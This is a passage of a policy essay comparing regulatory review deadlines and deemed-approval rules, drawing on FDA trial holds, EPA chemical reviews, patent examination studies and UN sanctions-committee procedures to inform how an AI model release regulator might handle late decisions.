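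Hold rates vary widely by product and over time. The FDA's centre for biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies, put 26 per cent of applications on hold in fiscal year 2021. The rate fell to 22 per cent, then 13 per cent, then 8.4 per cent by the third quarter of fiscal year 2024, an official told a conference, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). He credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new procedures and staff training. For drugs made from plants, *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found that about a quarter of applications through 2020 were initially held or withdrawn.

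A falling rate could mean that sponsors submit better applications or that reviewers have become more reluctant to object. The published figures don't show which. They do suggest that the FDA examines applications before the deadline, since it would be unlikely to stop one in ten without reading them.

Critics think the short deadline leads the FDA to impose some unnecessary holds, and they suspect that it asks questions to buy time. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official who now represents companies, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on day 29, and that some trials never come off hold, even after several rounds of questions. The drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, up from 234 in 2018, though 121 of the 380 were partial holds, which stop only some of a sponsor's trials.

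Late questions also have a more innocent explanation. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA must try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold. A reviewer who finds the problem in the fourth week has only a few days to do this, and the FDA cannot pause the first 30 days while the sponsor looks for an answer. A hold is then the only safe way to get more time. The head of the biologics centre also blamed inexperienced sponsors, incomplete applications and his own staff's workload.

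### More work before day one

The FDA is now trying to shorten the route to a first trial without changing the 30-day review period. In a pilot programme that it opened in September 2026, sponsors prepare their applications with outside experts. According to FDA (2026), these could be academic medical centres, contract research organisations or regulatory advisers. Sponsors submit the animal studies, manufacturing data and trial plan as each is ready, and the agency comments on each part.

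Mikhail, acting director of the FDA's biologics centre, explains in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that the formal clock starts only when the last part arrives. Wicks (2026), a lawyer, concludes in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the programme is more about what happens before the 30-day review than about making that review faster.

FDA comments on each part could save a sponsor from discovering a serious problem on day 29. How much time the pilot saves will depend on how quickly the FDA sends those comments, because the 30-day limit doesn't cover them, just as Europe's merger deadlines don't cover the talks before filing. The FDA is due to choose the first group of eight to ten sponsors and their partners by 18 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026).

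The FDA has also asked Congress for a larger change. Its fiscal year 2027 budget proposal includes a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway" as an alternative to the present application, as quoted by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). National Law Review describes the pathway as an optional route for some phase 1 trials with good enough existing laboratory and animal data.

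### China's change to implied permission

China used to require explicit permission for every drug trial, and sponsors could wait more than a year for it. Since 2018, sponsors have been able to start a trial if the regulator's review centre raises no objection within 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. China has since added a 30-working-day track for eligible innovative drugs.

The Economist reported in 2025 that the time needed to get permission for a human trial had fallen from 501 days to 87. It also reported that the regulator had quadrupled its workforce between 2015 and 2018 and had cleared a backlog of some 20,000 drug applications. With four times the staff, the regulator would probably have become much faster under the old rule too. The new average is close to the limit of 60 working days, so reviewers seem to use nearly all the time they have, as they do at CFIUS.

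The number of trials in China has also grown. China ran less than 8 per cent of the world's clinical trials in 2010 and had overtaken the United States in annual registrations by 2020, according to research cited in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out*. It passed the United States in phase 1 trials in 2021. By 2024 it accounted for 39 per cent of all registered trials, according to an FDA presentation cited in Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* (2026).

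Most of this growth should not be credited to implied permission. China rose from under 8 per cent in 2010 to first place by 2020, so it must have been growing quickly well before the 2018 rule could have had much effect. Chinese trials can also enrol patients two to three times faster than American ones. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) attributes China's advantage to better trial infrastructure as well as simpler regulation.

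The comparison with the United States is the strongest reason for doubt. The United States lost ground even though its limit of 30 calendar days was shorter than China's throughout, and even the new Chinese track takes about six weeks. Mikhail says that a phase 1 trial can take up to two years in the United States, against nine months in China, and a 30-day review explains very little of that gap. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, told BioSpace that most early delays arise mainly at the hospitals and clinics that run the trials, not at the FDA.

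So the Chinese reform probably removed a serious bottleneck, but a country that already has a short review can't expect the same gain from shortening it again. Australia goes further than China or the United States. Under its notification scheme, the regulator leaves review of the study data before a trial to ethics committees, and sponsors can begin dosing within five to six weeks. On paper, this is no faster than the American 30 days, but the five to six weeks include more of the preparation.

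### New chemicals: from silence to a required finding

In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new industrial chemical. The agency could extend the review or restrict the chemical, but if it did neither, the company could start production when the review period ended.

Companies had to hand over the safety data they possessed, but they generally didn't have to generate any. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA often had to estimate a chemical's dangers from those of similar chemicals. Before it could require tests, it had to show that the chemical might be risky, which is hard to do without test results.

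Congress changed the default in June 2016, and the EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before production begins. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If it finds a possible risk or too little information, it must issue an order restricting the chemical, for example by limiting its uses or requiring tests. The review period is still 90 days and can be extended, but a company that hears nothing by the deadline has to keep waiting.

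If the EPA misses the deadline, the law requires it to refund the company's fee, but it still has to make the finding. The refund does little to help a company with an idle factory. Companies can also agree to suspend the clock, much as merging companies sign timing agreements, and they may well do so if the alternative is a restrictive order based on incomplete data.

| Request | Review period | If the agency stays silent |
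|---|---|---|
| First US trial of a drug | 30 days | The trial may start |
| US emergency research without consent | 30 days | The trial may not start |
| Lifting a US clinical hold | 30 days | The hold continues |
| Drug trial in China, since 2018 | 60 working days | The trial may start |
| New US chemical, before 2016 | 90 days | Production may start |
| New US chemical, since 2016 | 90 days | Production may not start, and the EPA refunds the fee |

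The EPA has missed most of its deadlines under the new rule. In 2023 the GAO reported that the agency typically finished less than 10 per cent of its new chemical reviews within 90 days. In May 2025 the EPA said that more than 500 new chemicals were past their legal deadline and that it would move staff to work on the backlog.

### Two readings of the backlog

Chemical manufacturers see the backlog as evidence that the 2016 reform has stalled innovation. A company can't promise a new material to a customer if it doesn't know whether the review will take three months or two years, and it may launch the product abroad instead. Delay can also harm health, because some new chemicals are safer than the ones they would replace, and the older chemicals stay on the market during the EPA's review.

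Public health and environmental groups answer that the old system was quick because it let chemicals through without proper examination. The 15 per cent figure supports them, but the EPA did screen the notices, and the GAO reported in 2005 that action had been taken to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of about 32,000 new chemicals. For the rest, people outside the agency could not easily tell whether a reviewer had judged the chemical safe or had lacked the evidence to object.

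The two periods are also hard to compare. Before 2016 an expired deadline ended the review, so the EPA could hardly build up a backlog of unanswered notices. The same staff shortage that now delays reviews would then have let chemicals onto the market with little scrutiny. The GAO blamed the missed deadlines partly on poor workforce planning, which a change in the default wouldn't fix.

Industry's complaint is still serious. Fewer than one in ten reviews finish on time, which is not what Congress intended, and safer substitutes wait in the same queue as dangerous chemicals.

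Congress returned to the subject in 2025 and 2026, partly because the EPA's power to charge fees under the 2016 law was due to expire at the end of September 2026. In January 2026 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a draft bill meant to speed up reviews of new chemicals. Lawmakers could choose a compromise between the present rule and the old one, such as letting silence count as permission only for small quantities or for close relatives of chemicals the EPA already knows well.

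The EPA used to let a company that planned to make up to 10,000 kilograms of a new chemical a year apply for an exemption and start production if it heard nothing for 30 days. The agency ended that arrangement in December 2024, and companies now need its explicit approval for small quantities too.

### Why silence is safer for a trial than for a chemical

If the FDA wrongly lets a phase 1 trial begin, the mistake at first exposes only a few dozen people, who have agreed to take part and whom doctors are watching. Under the old chemicals law, if the EPA had not objected by day 90, a company could be free to make unlimited amounts of a new chemical. Once the company had started, the EPA added the chemical to its official inventory, and other companies could generally make it without a review of their own. A mistake by the EPA could therefore spread through an industry before anyone noticed.

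A small first trial can still cause serious harm. In London in 2006, all six volunteers who received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 became critically ill within hours. The British regulator had explicitly approved the trial, so explicit approval didn't prevent the harm either. Because the trial was small, only six people were harmed. All six survived, and doctors recognised the problem the same day.

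Monitoring gives the reviewer a second chance to catch risks. A drug sponsor that learns of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, and suspects the drug caused it, must tell the FDA within seven days. In April 2026 the agency announced two trials that would send it safety signals in real time, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Makes Case for Overhauling Early Clinical Development to Reclaim US Leadership* (2026). By contrast, harm from an industrial chemical may take decades to appear, and an illness can be very hard to trace to one substance.

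The reviewer must also be able to act on what it learns. The FDA can suspend a running trial by telephone, and if people are in immediate and substantial danger, it can terminate the application without a prior hearing. The sponsor then has to end its trials and recall or dispose of unused supplies. This works because the sponsor knows where the drug is and who has taken it. The EPA can restrict a chemical that is already in use, but it can't recover what has reached rivers or people's blood. Publishing a model's weights is closer to selling a chemical than to running a trial, because the released copies can't all be recovered either.

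## What deadlines do to the quality of decisions

A regulator can meet its deadline and still make a bad decision. The best-known evidence comes from the FDA's decisions on whether companies may sell new drugs, which it makes years after the 30-day review of a first trial. Research on American patent examiners isolates the effect of review time more clearly. In both cases, less time seems to produce more mistaken approvals, though researchers have argued about the drug evidence since 2008.

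### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no deadline for deciding on new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In exchange, the FDA accepted review deadlines of six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. After 1997, the 12-month limit fell to ten months. The FDA has to meet these deadlines for nine drugs in ten, and repeated lateness could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

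In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before one of these deadlines with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14 per cent later left the market or received a "black-box" warning, the most prominent safety warning on an American drug label, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

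The FDA found mistakes in the data, and the researchers published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates of safety problems as 15 per cent for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent for 226 others, all from 1993 to 2005. The odds of a safety problem (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were therefore a little over three times as high near a deadline, compared with about five times in the original figures.

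These percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few misclassified warnings can change the result noticeably. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records were also missing many.

The FDA also disputed the explanation. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* that the agency doesn't approve a drug before it is ready and can always refuse if it has doubts. She described the FDA's legal position correctly, but the power to refuse doesn't settle whether a deadline affects how soon reviewers consider themselves ready, as the study suggested.

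### The 2012 follow-up

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a still-pending drug in each month of its review, using 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008.

Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, approval in the tenth month became much more likely. This pattern is hard to explain without the deadlines.

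The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts. But few drugs are ever withdrawn for safety reasons, so the estimates are imprecise. The published standard errors are consistent with odds about 1.2 to 8.7 times as high for a warning and about 1.5 to 32 times as high for a withdrawal.

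Difficult drugs might take longer to review and cause more problems later, whatever the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, the company's experience and the year of submission. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed, and found similar results. Their comparison group included drugs approved well after a deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too. But they accept that a study without random assignment can't rule out every other explanation.

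The researchers' own explanation is that a deadline is most likely to squeeze the steps that come late in a review. At the FDA, these include consulting outside advisers and settling the wording of a drug's label. FDA staff raised the same worry in a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general. The researchers also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. If an AI regulator left the testing of safeguards until last, a deadline could squeeze that too.

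Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had replied to the 2008 study, also challenged the new results in *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli). A more recent survey of research on FDA decisions, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, calls the finding a "potential link" between deadlines and the quality of decisions. That wording seems about right for the effect on safety but too cautious for the effect on timing.

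The deadlines may have been worth having even if the safety effect is real. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and patients who needed the drugs got them sooner. Carpenter and colleagues themselves say the net benefit may have been positive.

Removing legal deadlines might not end the rush, either. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals worldwide jump in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even where no quota or financial year explains it. Drugs approved at these times are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. A drug shouldn't be more dangerous because its review ended just before a holiday, so the difficulty of the cases is a less convincing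 explanation here, although a hurried office may choose to clear certain kinds of file first. In a Cato Institute brief with the same title, the researchers suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or reviewing some hurried ones again before they become final.

### Patent examiners with half the time

American patent law has something close to deemed approval. It presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't give a reason to refuse it must grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of only 19 hours on an application, including the search for earlier inventions that might rule it out.

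The Patent Office sets the hours an examiner gets per application by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts that time by about 10 to 15 per cent. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at GS-7, a junior grade, and 23.4 at GS-14, a senior one. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) tracked the same examiners over their careers as promotions cut their time, using data on more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners.

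The examiners granted more patents after every promotion. Between GS-7 and GS-14, as their time fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. This is a large change relative to the average grant rate of 68 per cent. The examiners also did less of the searching and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time to justify.

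This is better evidence than the drug studies provide, because supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so senior examiners don't simply receive better inventions. Promotion also changes other things, such as giving examiners at the higher grades the right to sign off on their own decisions. But grant rates also rose after the early promotions, which cut the time examiners had without giving them that right.

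Many of the extra patents that American examiners granted after a promotion appear to have been mistakes, rather than good applications that junior examiners would have refused. Frakes and Wasserman checked what happened when the same inventors applied in Europe and Japan, where the legal tests are similar but the offices spend more on each application. Patents that American examiners granted after a promotion were less likely to be granted there than those granted before one.

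The size of the effect won't carry over to AI review, because an AI review would last longer than 19 hours and a court can cancel a bad patent years later. The reason for the effect probably would carry over. If a reviewer must find and justify an objection before time runs out, less time means fewer objections. A regulator that loses its power to object at a deadline is in a similar position.

### What waits while the urgent file is open

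Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, studied deadlines for American federal agencies, mostly for writing regulations, and found that deadlines speed agencies up, but only modestly. Because staff and money are limited, a deadline also moves effort away from tasks that don't have one.

Deadlines can draw staff away from work that has none, and the harm to that work can be hard to see because nobody records a task as late if it never had a due date. Suppose an AI regulator has 60 days to answer each release request but no time limit for monitoring models already in use. When requests pile up, it will probably move people from monitoring to reviews. Its response times would then look good, but it would become worse at noticing harm and so less able to revoke an approval in time.

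Agencies under a deadline also take procedural shortcuts. Gersen and O'Connell found them more likely to issue "interim final" rules, which take effect before the usual public comment period. Many courts excuse an agency that skips required steps because of a legal deadline, and some examine the resulting decision less strictly, which makes the courts a weaker check on hurried decisions.

### What a late decision costs

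Whether silence should count as approval depends partly on the losses each extra day of review causes and the harm it might prevent. The comparison below is illustrative, and none of its figures come from the studies above. It starts on the day the deadline passes without a decision.

- *c* is the cost of each day's delay.
- *m* is the average further wait, in days, until the reviewer finishes.
- *q* is the chance that the request is harmful.
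- *d* is the chance that a finished review catches a harmful request.
- *H* is the damage that a harmful request would do.

Under deemed approval the developer goes ahead at once, and the expected harm is *q* × *H*. Under affirmative approval the developer waits, which costs *c* × *m*. The review then stops some of the harmful requests, and the expected harm falls to *q* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. Waiting therefore prevents expected harm of *q* × *d* × *H*, and deemed approval costs less only if

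*c* × *m* > *q* × *d* × *H*.

Suppose each day of delay costs $10 million and the review needs another 30 days, so waiting costs $300 million. If 1 per cent of requests are harmful and a finished review catches half of them, waiting stops a harmful request in 0.5 per cent of cases. Waiting is therefore cheaper than deemed approval only if a harmful request would do more than $60 billion of damage.

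If a recall would avert 90 per cent of the harm, only a tenth of *H* is at stake, and the break-even figure rises to $600 billion. A controlled service might come close to this if someone noticed the problem quickly. The figure for published weights would stay near $60 billion, because nobody can reliably recall them.

| Assumption changed | Break-even harm |
|---|---|
| None | $60 billion |
| A recall would avert 90 per cent of the harm | $600 billion |
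| The review takes another year instead of 30 days | $730 billion |
| 5 per cent of late requests are harmful instead of 1 per cent | $12 billion |
| The review takes another 10 days and catches 80 per cent | $12.5 billion |

The relevant chance of harm is the share of harmful requests among those still undecided at the deadline. This may be higher than the share among all requests, because reviewers tend to finish the easy ones first and a request may be late because something in it worries them. If 5 per cent of the late requests are harmful, the break-even figure falls to $12 billion.

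### What the comparison leaves out

A finished review can also wrongly refuse a harmless request, which adds to the cost of waiting. If it refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests and each refusal destroys $1 billion of value, the cost of waiting rises by about $20 million and the break-even figure rises to $64 billion. The change is small with these numbers, but it would be much larger with a very cautious regulator.

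The comparison also leaves out the deadline's effect on reviews finished on time. If reviewers rush to meet the deadline, they may miss more problems. If the harm from a missed problem is $60 billion, a fall in the detection rate from 50 to 40 per cent would add $60 million of expected harm to every request affected. This could easily outweigh whatever the rule for late requests saves, since most requests may never be late.

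A developer that expects deemed approval could also file 20 slightly different models in the same week, hoping that some would go through unread. The patent system has a related problem with applicants who keep refiling, and Frakes and Wasserman propose limiting repeat applications for the same invention. An AI law could count closely related models as one request, or stop the review clock when a developer has too many requests open.

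The reviewer may refuse a request just to avoid missing the deadline, as American states can do with dam certifications. The drug studies provide little evidence of how common this is, because they cover only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. But Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection just before the deadline often returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the FDA's reputation than a bad approval. If an AI regulator behaved like this, deemed approval would save less time than assumed in the comparison, because the developer would have to apply again.

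Some of the harms can't be given a meaningful dollar value. An appeals court pointed out in a 1980 case that Wu cites that delay can hurt competitors and the public as well as the applicant. A delayed model might have helped hospitals, or helped defenders find software vulnerabilities before attackers did. On the other side, a dollar figure for a catastrophe that killed a million people would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever chose it. The people who lose money from a delay are also rarely the ones a harmful release would hurt, so a rule with a lower total cost isn't necessarily fair.

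The formula is still useful for checking an argument. Someone who supports deemed approval for irreversible releases has to believe that late requests are very rarely harmful, that the review would catch little, or that the damage would be limited. An argument for unlimited review has to include a realistic estimate of the wait.

### Why staff matter more than the deadline

The rule for a missed deadline mainly determines who is worse off when a review is late. Funding and staffing affect whether the review is late, how late it is, and how many problems reviewers find.

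In the first row of the table, where harm is $40 billion, waiting costs $500 million per late request in delay and expected harm. Deemed approval costs $400 million, so it saves $100 million. If the regulator hires enough people to finish in another 10 days and catch 80 per cent of harmful requests, waiting costs $180 million. Hiring then saves $220 million more per late request than deemed approval alone, and it makes waiting the better rule.

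Understaffing, by contrast, raises the break-even figure. If reviewers are so stretched that they catch only 5 per cent of harmful requests, the figure rises from $60 billion to $600 billion. Deemed approval then looks attractive because the review catches so little. A government in that position would do better to fix the review, at least for decisions it can't undo.

Setting a deadline does not give an agency more reviewers. Mastrodimos (2023) counts more than 1,400 statutory deadlines that US federal agencies have failed to meet. R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* cites one report in which agencies missed 47 per cent of the deadlines in the 2010 health care law, and another in which they failed to complete 78 per cent of required actions on time. Some of these delays were political, and *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* treats both political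 feasibility and agency capacity as limits on when a rule appears. But the EPA's backlog of new chemicals shows that a 90-day limit can do little for an agency without enough reviewers.

The FDA got money and deadlines at the same time. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so the deadlines alone don't explain the faster reviews. The change in staff numbers also makes it harder to judge how the deadlines affected safety, though Carpenter and colleagues controlled for staffing when they studied the timing of approvals.

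In 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application without changing the legal standard, which allows a more direct test. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman 2020) looked at patents on secondary features of drugs, such as the dose or how patients take the drug. The quality of these patents rose after the change, as measured by whether the European office also granted them and how often they ended up in court.

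The same study estimates that giving examiners 50 per cent more time for such patents would save more on later lawsuits alone than the extra examination would cost. It also estimates that one year of more careful reviews would bring cheaper generic drugs to market earlier, by a total of 16.9 years across all the drugs affected. The main doubt is whether companies would develop fewer new drugs if they expected to earn less from them. An AI regulator would face a similar question, since better reviews might discourage some useful models as well as dangerous ones.

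The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* notes that Congress can respond to a slow agency by giving it more resources or threatening its funding, and that a penalty written into law usually spurs an agency to act. But Carpenter and colleagues point out that a budget cut can make a slow agency slower. Taking fees away from an understaffed regulator could have the same effect.

Fees can also influence decisions. Frakes and Wasserman argue that the Patent Office's fee schedule gives it a financial reason to grant patents when money is short. An AI regulator could avoid this by charging developers when they file and keeping the fee whether or not it approves the application.

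Extra money takes time to work, however. A junior examiner of AI patents needs almost twice as many hours per application as a senior one, and a new AI regulator would start with mostly junior staff. If its deadlines applied in full from the first day, they would be hardest to meet at the start, before its reviewers had gained experience. Longer deadlines in the first year or two would give the regulator time to train them.

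## Deadlines when several governments must agree

When several governments share a decision, one that isn't ready on time can hold up a request even if most of the others are. Committees of states often deal with this through a no-objection procedure, in which a circulated proposal passes unless a member objects within a fixed time. This works like deemed approval, except that any one member can block the proposal.

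### Silence at NATO

All NATO decisions need consensus, as NATO explains on its website. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, this means only that no government objects, so none has to vote in favour. During the Kosovo conflict, Greece was plainly uncomfortable with going to war, but it chose not to object because it knew its allies wanted to act against Serbia.

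Under NATO's "silence procedure", members receive a draft decision with a deadline, and the decision stands unless a government objects ("breaks silence") before then. FOI's *NATO decision-making* (2024) argues that this lets the allies keep their consensus rule even when they disagree.

Suppose ten governments have ten days to answer, but three have just lost an election and have nobody to sign a reply. If the rules require ten written approvals, those three absences block the decision. Under a no-objection procedure, silence counts as consent, so the decision can still pass. A government that objects on day nine stops the decision under either rule. At NATO, for example, officials can't overrule such an objection.

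Silence also reveals little about what a government thinks. It may agree, have doubts it would rather not voice, or not have read the file. This matters more for a safety review than for a joint statement, because ten governments could all stay silent without any of them having done a review.

### The Iraq sanctions committee

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council banned most trade with Iraq. It also set up a committee of its 15 members, called the 661 Committee after the resolution that created it. From December 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend part of the proceeds on humanitarian goods. The committee worked by consensus, so any member could put an export contract on hold indefinitely.

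In Resolution 1284 (United Nations, 1999), the Council told the committee to decide on humanitarian applications within a target of two working days. The resolution attached no consequence to missing the target, and holds kept growing. China's ambassador said in a debate that contracts worth $700 million were on hold in October 1999 and $1.7 billion by March 2000 (United Nations, 2000). By July 2002, 2,200 contracts worth almost $5.5 billion were on hold (United Nations, *Weekly Update*, 2002), which seems to have been about the peak.

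Part of the growth came from changes in the programme itself. Its revenue rose from about $2 billion per six-month phase at the start to more than $7 billion by early 2000, and Iraq bought more electrical and industrial equipment, which raises more security concerns than food does. The two-day target may even have encouraged holds, because a reviewer who couldn't finish in time could place one instead.

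### Security reasons and the charge of obstruction

The United States alone had about 1,000 contracts on hold in March 2000, out of more than 10,000 that the UN had received. Its deputy ambassador, James Cunningham, explained the holds to the Security Council in unusual detail (Washington File, *Ambassador Cunningham's Security Council Remarks on Iraq*, 2000).

Nearly 400 of the holds concerned possible dual-use goods, meaning civilian products that could also help a weapons programme. Some pumps, for example, have military uses if they are made of certain materials, and contracts often didn't specify the material. No weapons inspectors were working in Iraq at the time to check where such goods ended up. Another 166 contracts involved companies that Washington linked to sanctions violations.

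The United States was waiting for suppliers to send information on more than a third of the 1,000. For 339, American officials hadn't yet reviewed the information suppliers had sent. (The groups overlap, since they add up to more than 1,000.) Cunningham conceded that such waits were inappropriate and said his government's staffing had not kept pace with the number of contracts.

Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, told the same meeting that members were delaying humanitarian contracts on "artificial pretexts" while similar goods from other countries went through. China complained that the committee had approved power generators but not the cables they needed. Human Rights Watch (2000) criticised a hold on a dredger for Iraq's main port, where ships carrying food were slow to unload without it. Cunningham replied that about 90 per cent of the goods Iraq had requested had gone through. He denied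 any political or commercial motive and hinted that some critics had such motives.

The best evidence on this is what the Americans did that month, when they lifted the hold on the dredger, re-examined about 90 held contracts and decided to release about 70. Cunningham warned that they had started with the most questionable holds, so they might release a smaller share of the rest. Still, the releases suggest that many holds had lasted only because nobody had looked at them again.

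The consensus rule protected other members' interests too. A member that can veto a contract can usually also veto improvements to the procedure. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The United Nations Oil-for-Food Program* (2005), the Republican chairman, Ed Whitfield, said that countries whose companies profited from Iraq's abuses had resisted reforms. The senior Democrat, Bart Stupak, pointed out that members had refused to send Syria a letter about an oil pipeline because the United States wouldn't discuss illegal trade through Jordan and Turkey.

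### What Resolution 1409 changed

In May 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1409, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq, Extends ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme* (2002). The resolution introduced a Goods Review List of military-related items. Experts from the UN's weapons inspectorate and the International Atomic Energy Agency checked each application against the list. If they found no listed items, the contract went ahead without going to the committee. Outright military goods remained banned.

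| Step | Working days | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The UN's Iraq office registers the application | 10 | The procedure doesn't say |
| Experts check it against the list | 10 | Approved |
| The exporting side may contest a finding | 10 | The listed item goes to the committee |
| The committee decides on the listed item | 10 | Approved |
| The committee considers extra information it requested | 20 | Approved |

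An application with a listed item could therefore take 40 working days, or eight weeks, if nobody asked a question. Unlisted items in the same contract could go ahead separately. The committee had to explain a refusal, and the exporting side then had 30 working days to ask it to reconsider.

The new rules left the veto in place, because the committee still decided under its existing procedures. But a member that stayed silent for ten days lost its chance to object, which made it harder to block a contract by doing nothing. A single member could still stop the ten-day countdown by asking for more information. If the applicant didn't answer within 90 days, the UN stopped work on the application, which lapsed after another 90 days.

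### What happened to the holds

The UN returned some of the old contracts to exporters because they contained items on existing weapons-related lists, and put the rest through the new procedure. The UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003) states that by the end of 2002 the experts had reassessed 1,860 contracts worth $4.7 billion. In 969 of them, or 52 per cent, they found nothing on the list, and the UN approved the sales. The goods included medicines, water-treatment equipment and generators.

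This is fairly damaging to the old system, although it doesn't prove that all 969 holds were unreasonable when members placed them, because some suppliers had since provided missing details. For example, the committee had held an $80 million contract for two gas turbines since December 2000. The UN approved it in October 2002, after the supplier sent more technical information, according to a later United Nations *Weekly Update* (2002).

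The experts still had questions about 753 of the old contracts, which were worth almost $2.6 billion, more than half the value of everything they had reassessed. Those contracts were no longer officially on hold, but the exporters were still waiting. As in merger reviews, much of the delay now came from exchanging information.

Only 4.2 per cent of applications checked under the new procedure contained a listed item. By the end of the year, the committee had finished with 74 of these and had refused 53. So the committee refused most sensitive goods rather than letting them through under the ten-day default, which at least gave exporters a clear answer.

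The committee also used a no-objection procedure for goods outside the oil-for-food programme. In 2002 it handled 8,898 such applications. It approved 43 per cent and blocked 47 per cent, and most of the rest were on hold. Many of the blocks may have been justified, since Iraq was still under sanctions, but the procedure didn't stop members from objecting.

Faster approval also didn't guarantee delivery. According to the United Nations, the oil-for-food programme lacked the money in August 2002 for 1,156 UN-approved contracts worth about $2.4 billion.

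The governments then argued over which items belonged on the list. In November the United States wanted to extend the programme by only 90 days, instead of the usual 180, after the Pentagon made demands about certain items (MEES's *US Insists On Linking Oil-For-Food Program With Revised Goods Review List* (2002)). The Council adjusted the list in December, with Russia and Syria abstaining (the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme* (2002)). The invasion of Iraq followed in March 2003, so the new procedure was tested only briefly.

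### How a few holds become many

Holds can become common even if each member rarely places one. Suppose a committee has ten members and each independently holds 5 per cent of requests. The chance that no member holds a given request is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, so about 40 per cent of requests face at least one hold.

| Members | Requests held if one member is enough | Requests held if two must agree |
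|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 15 | 54% | 17% |

The 40 per cent figure assumes that governments decide independently, but real governments don't. If all ten object to exactly the same requests, only 5 per cent of requests are held, and if their objections never overlap, 50 per cent are. Close allies would probably object to many of the same requests, so 40 per cent is likely to be too high for them. It may be about right for a group whose members have different rivals and different companies to protect.

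The number of requests on hold at any time depends as much on how long holds last as on how often members place them. If the committee receives 20 requests a year and members hold eight of them, a 30-day limit on holds means fewer than one request is on hold at any time, on average. If holds last 22 months, like the one on the gas turbines, the average rises to about 15.

### Ways to limit a hold

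The mildest remedy is to require written reasons. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked the Iraq committee to explain holds in writing within 24 hours, but Human Rights Watch noted in March 2000 that the committee hadn't responded. Reasons would have helped suppliers who didn't know which details were missing. They do much less against a determined objector, who can cite "possible dual use" for almost any item.

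A hold could instead lapse after, say, 30 days unless the member renews it. This would have forced American officials either to read the 339 neglected files or to let the holds on them lapse. But an understaffed government could let a justified hold expire. A government can also renew by habit, much as PacifiCorp sent the same one-page letter about its dams every year.

Requiring a second member to support a renewal makes a lasting hold harder to impose. In the example above, with ten members, the share of requests facing a lasting hold would fall from 40 to about 9 per cent. Requiring a majority would reduce it to almost nothing if the members judged independently. But the second member may support the renewal as a favour to an ally, and a majority may consist of governments that haven't studied the request.

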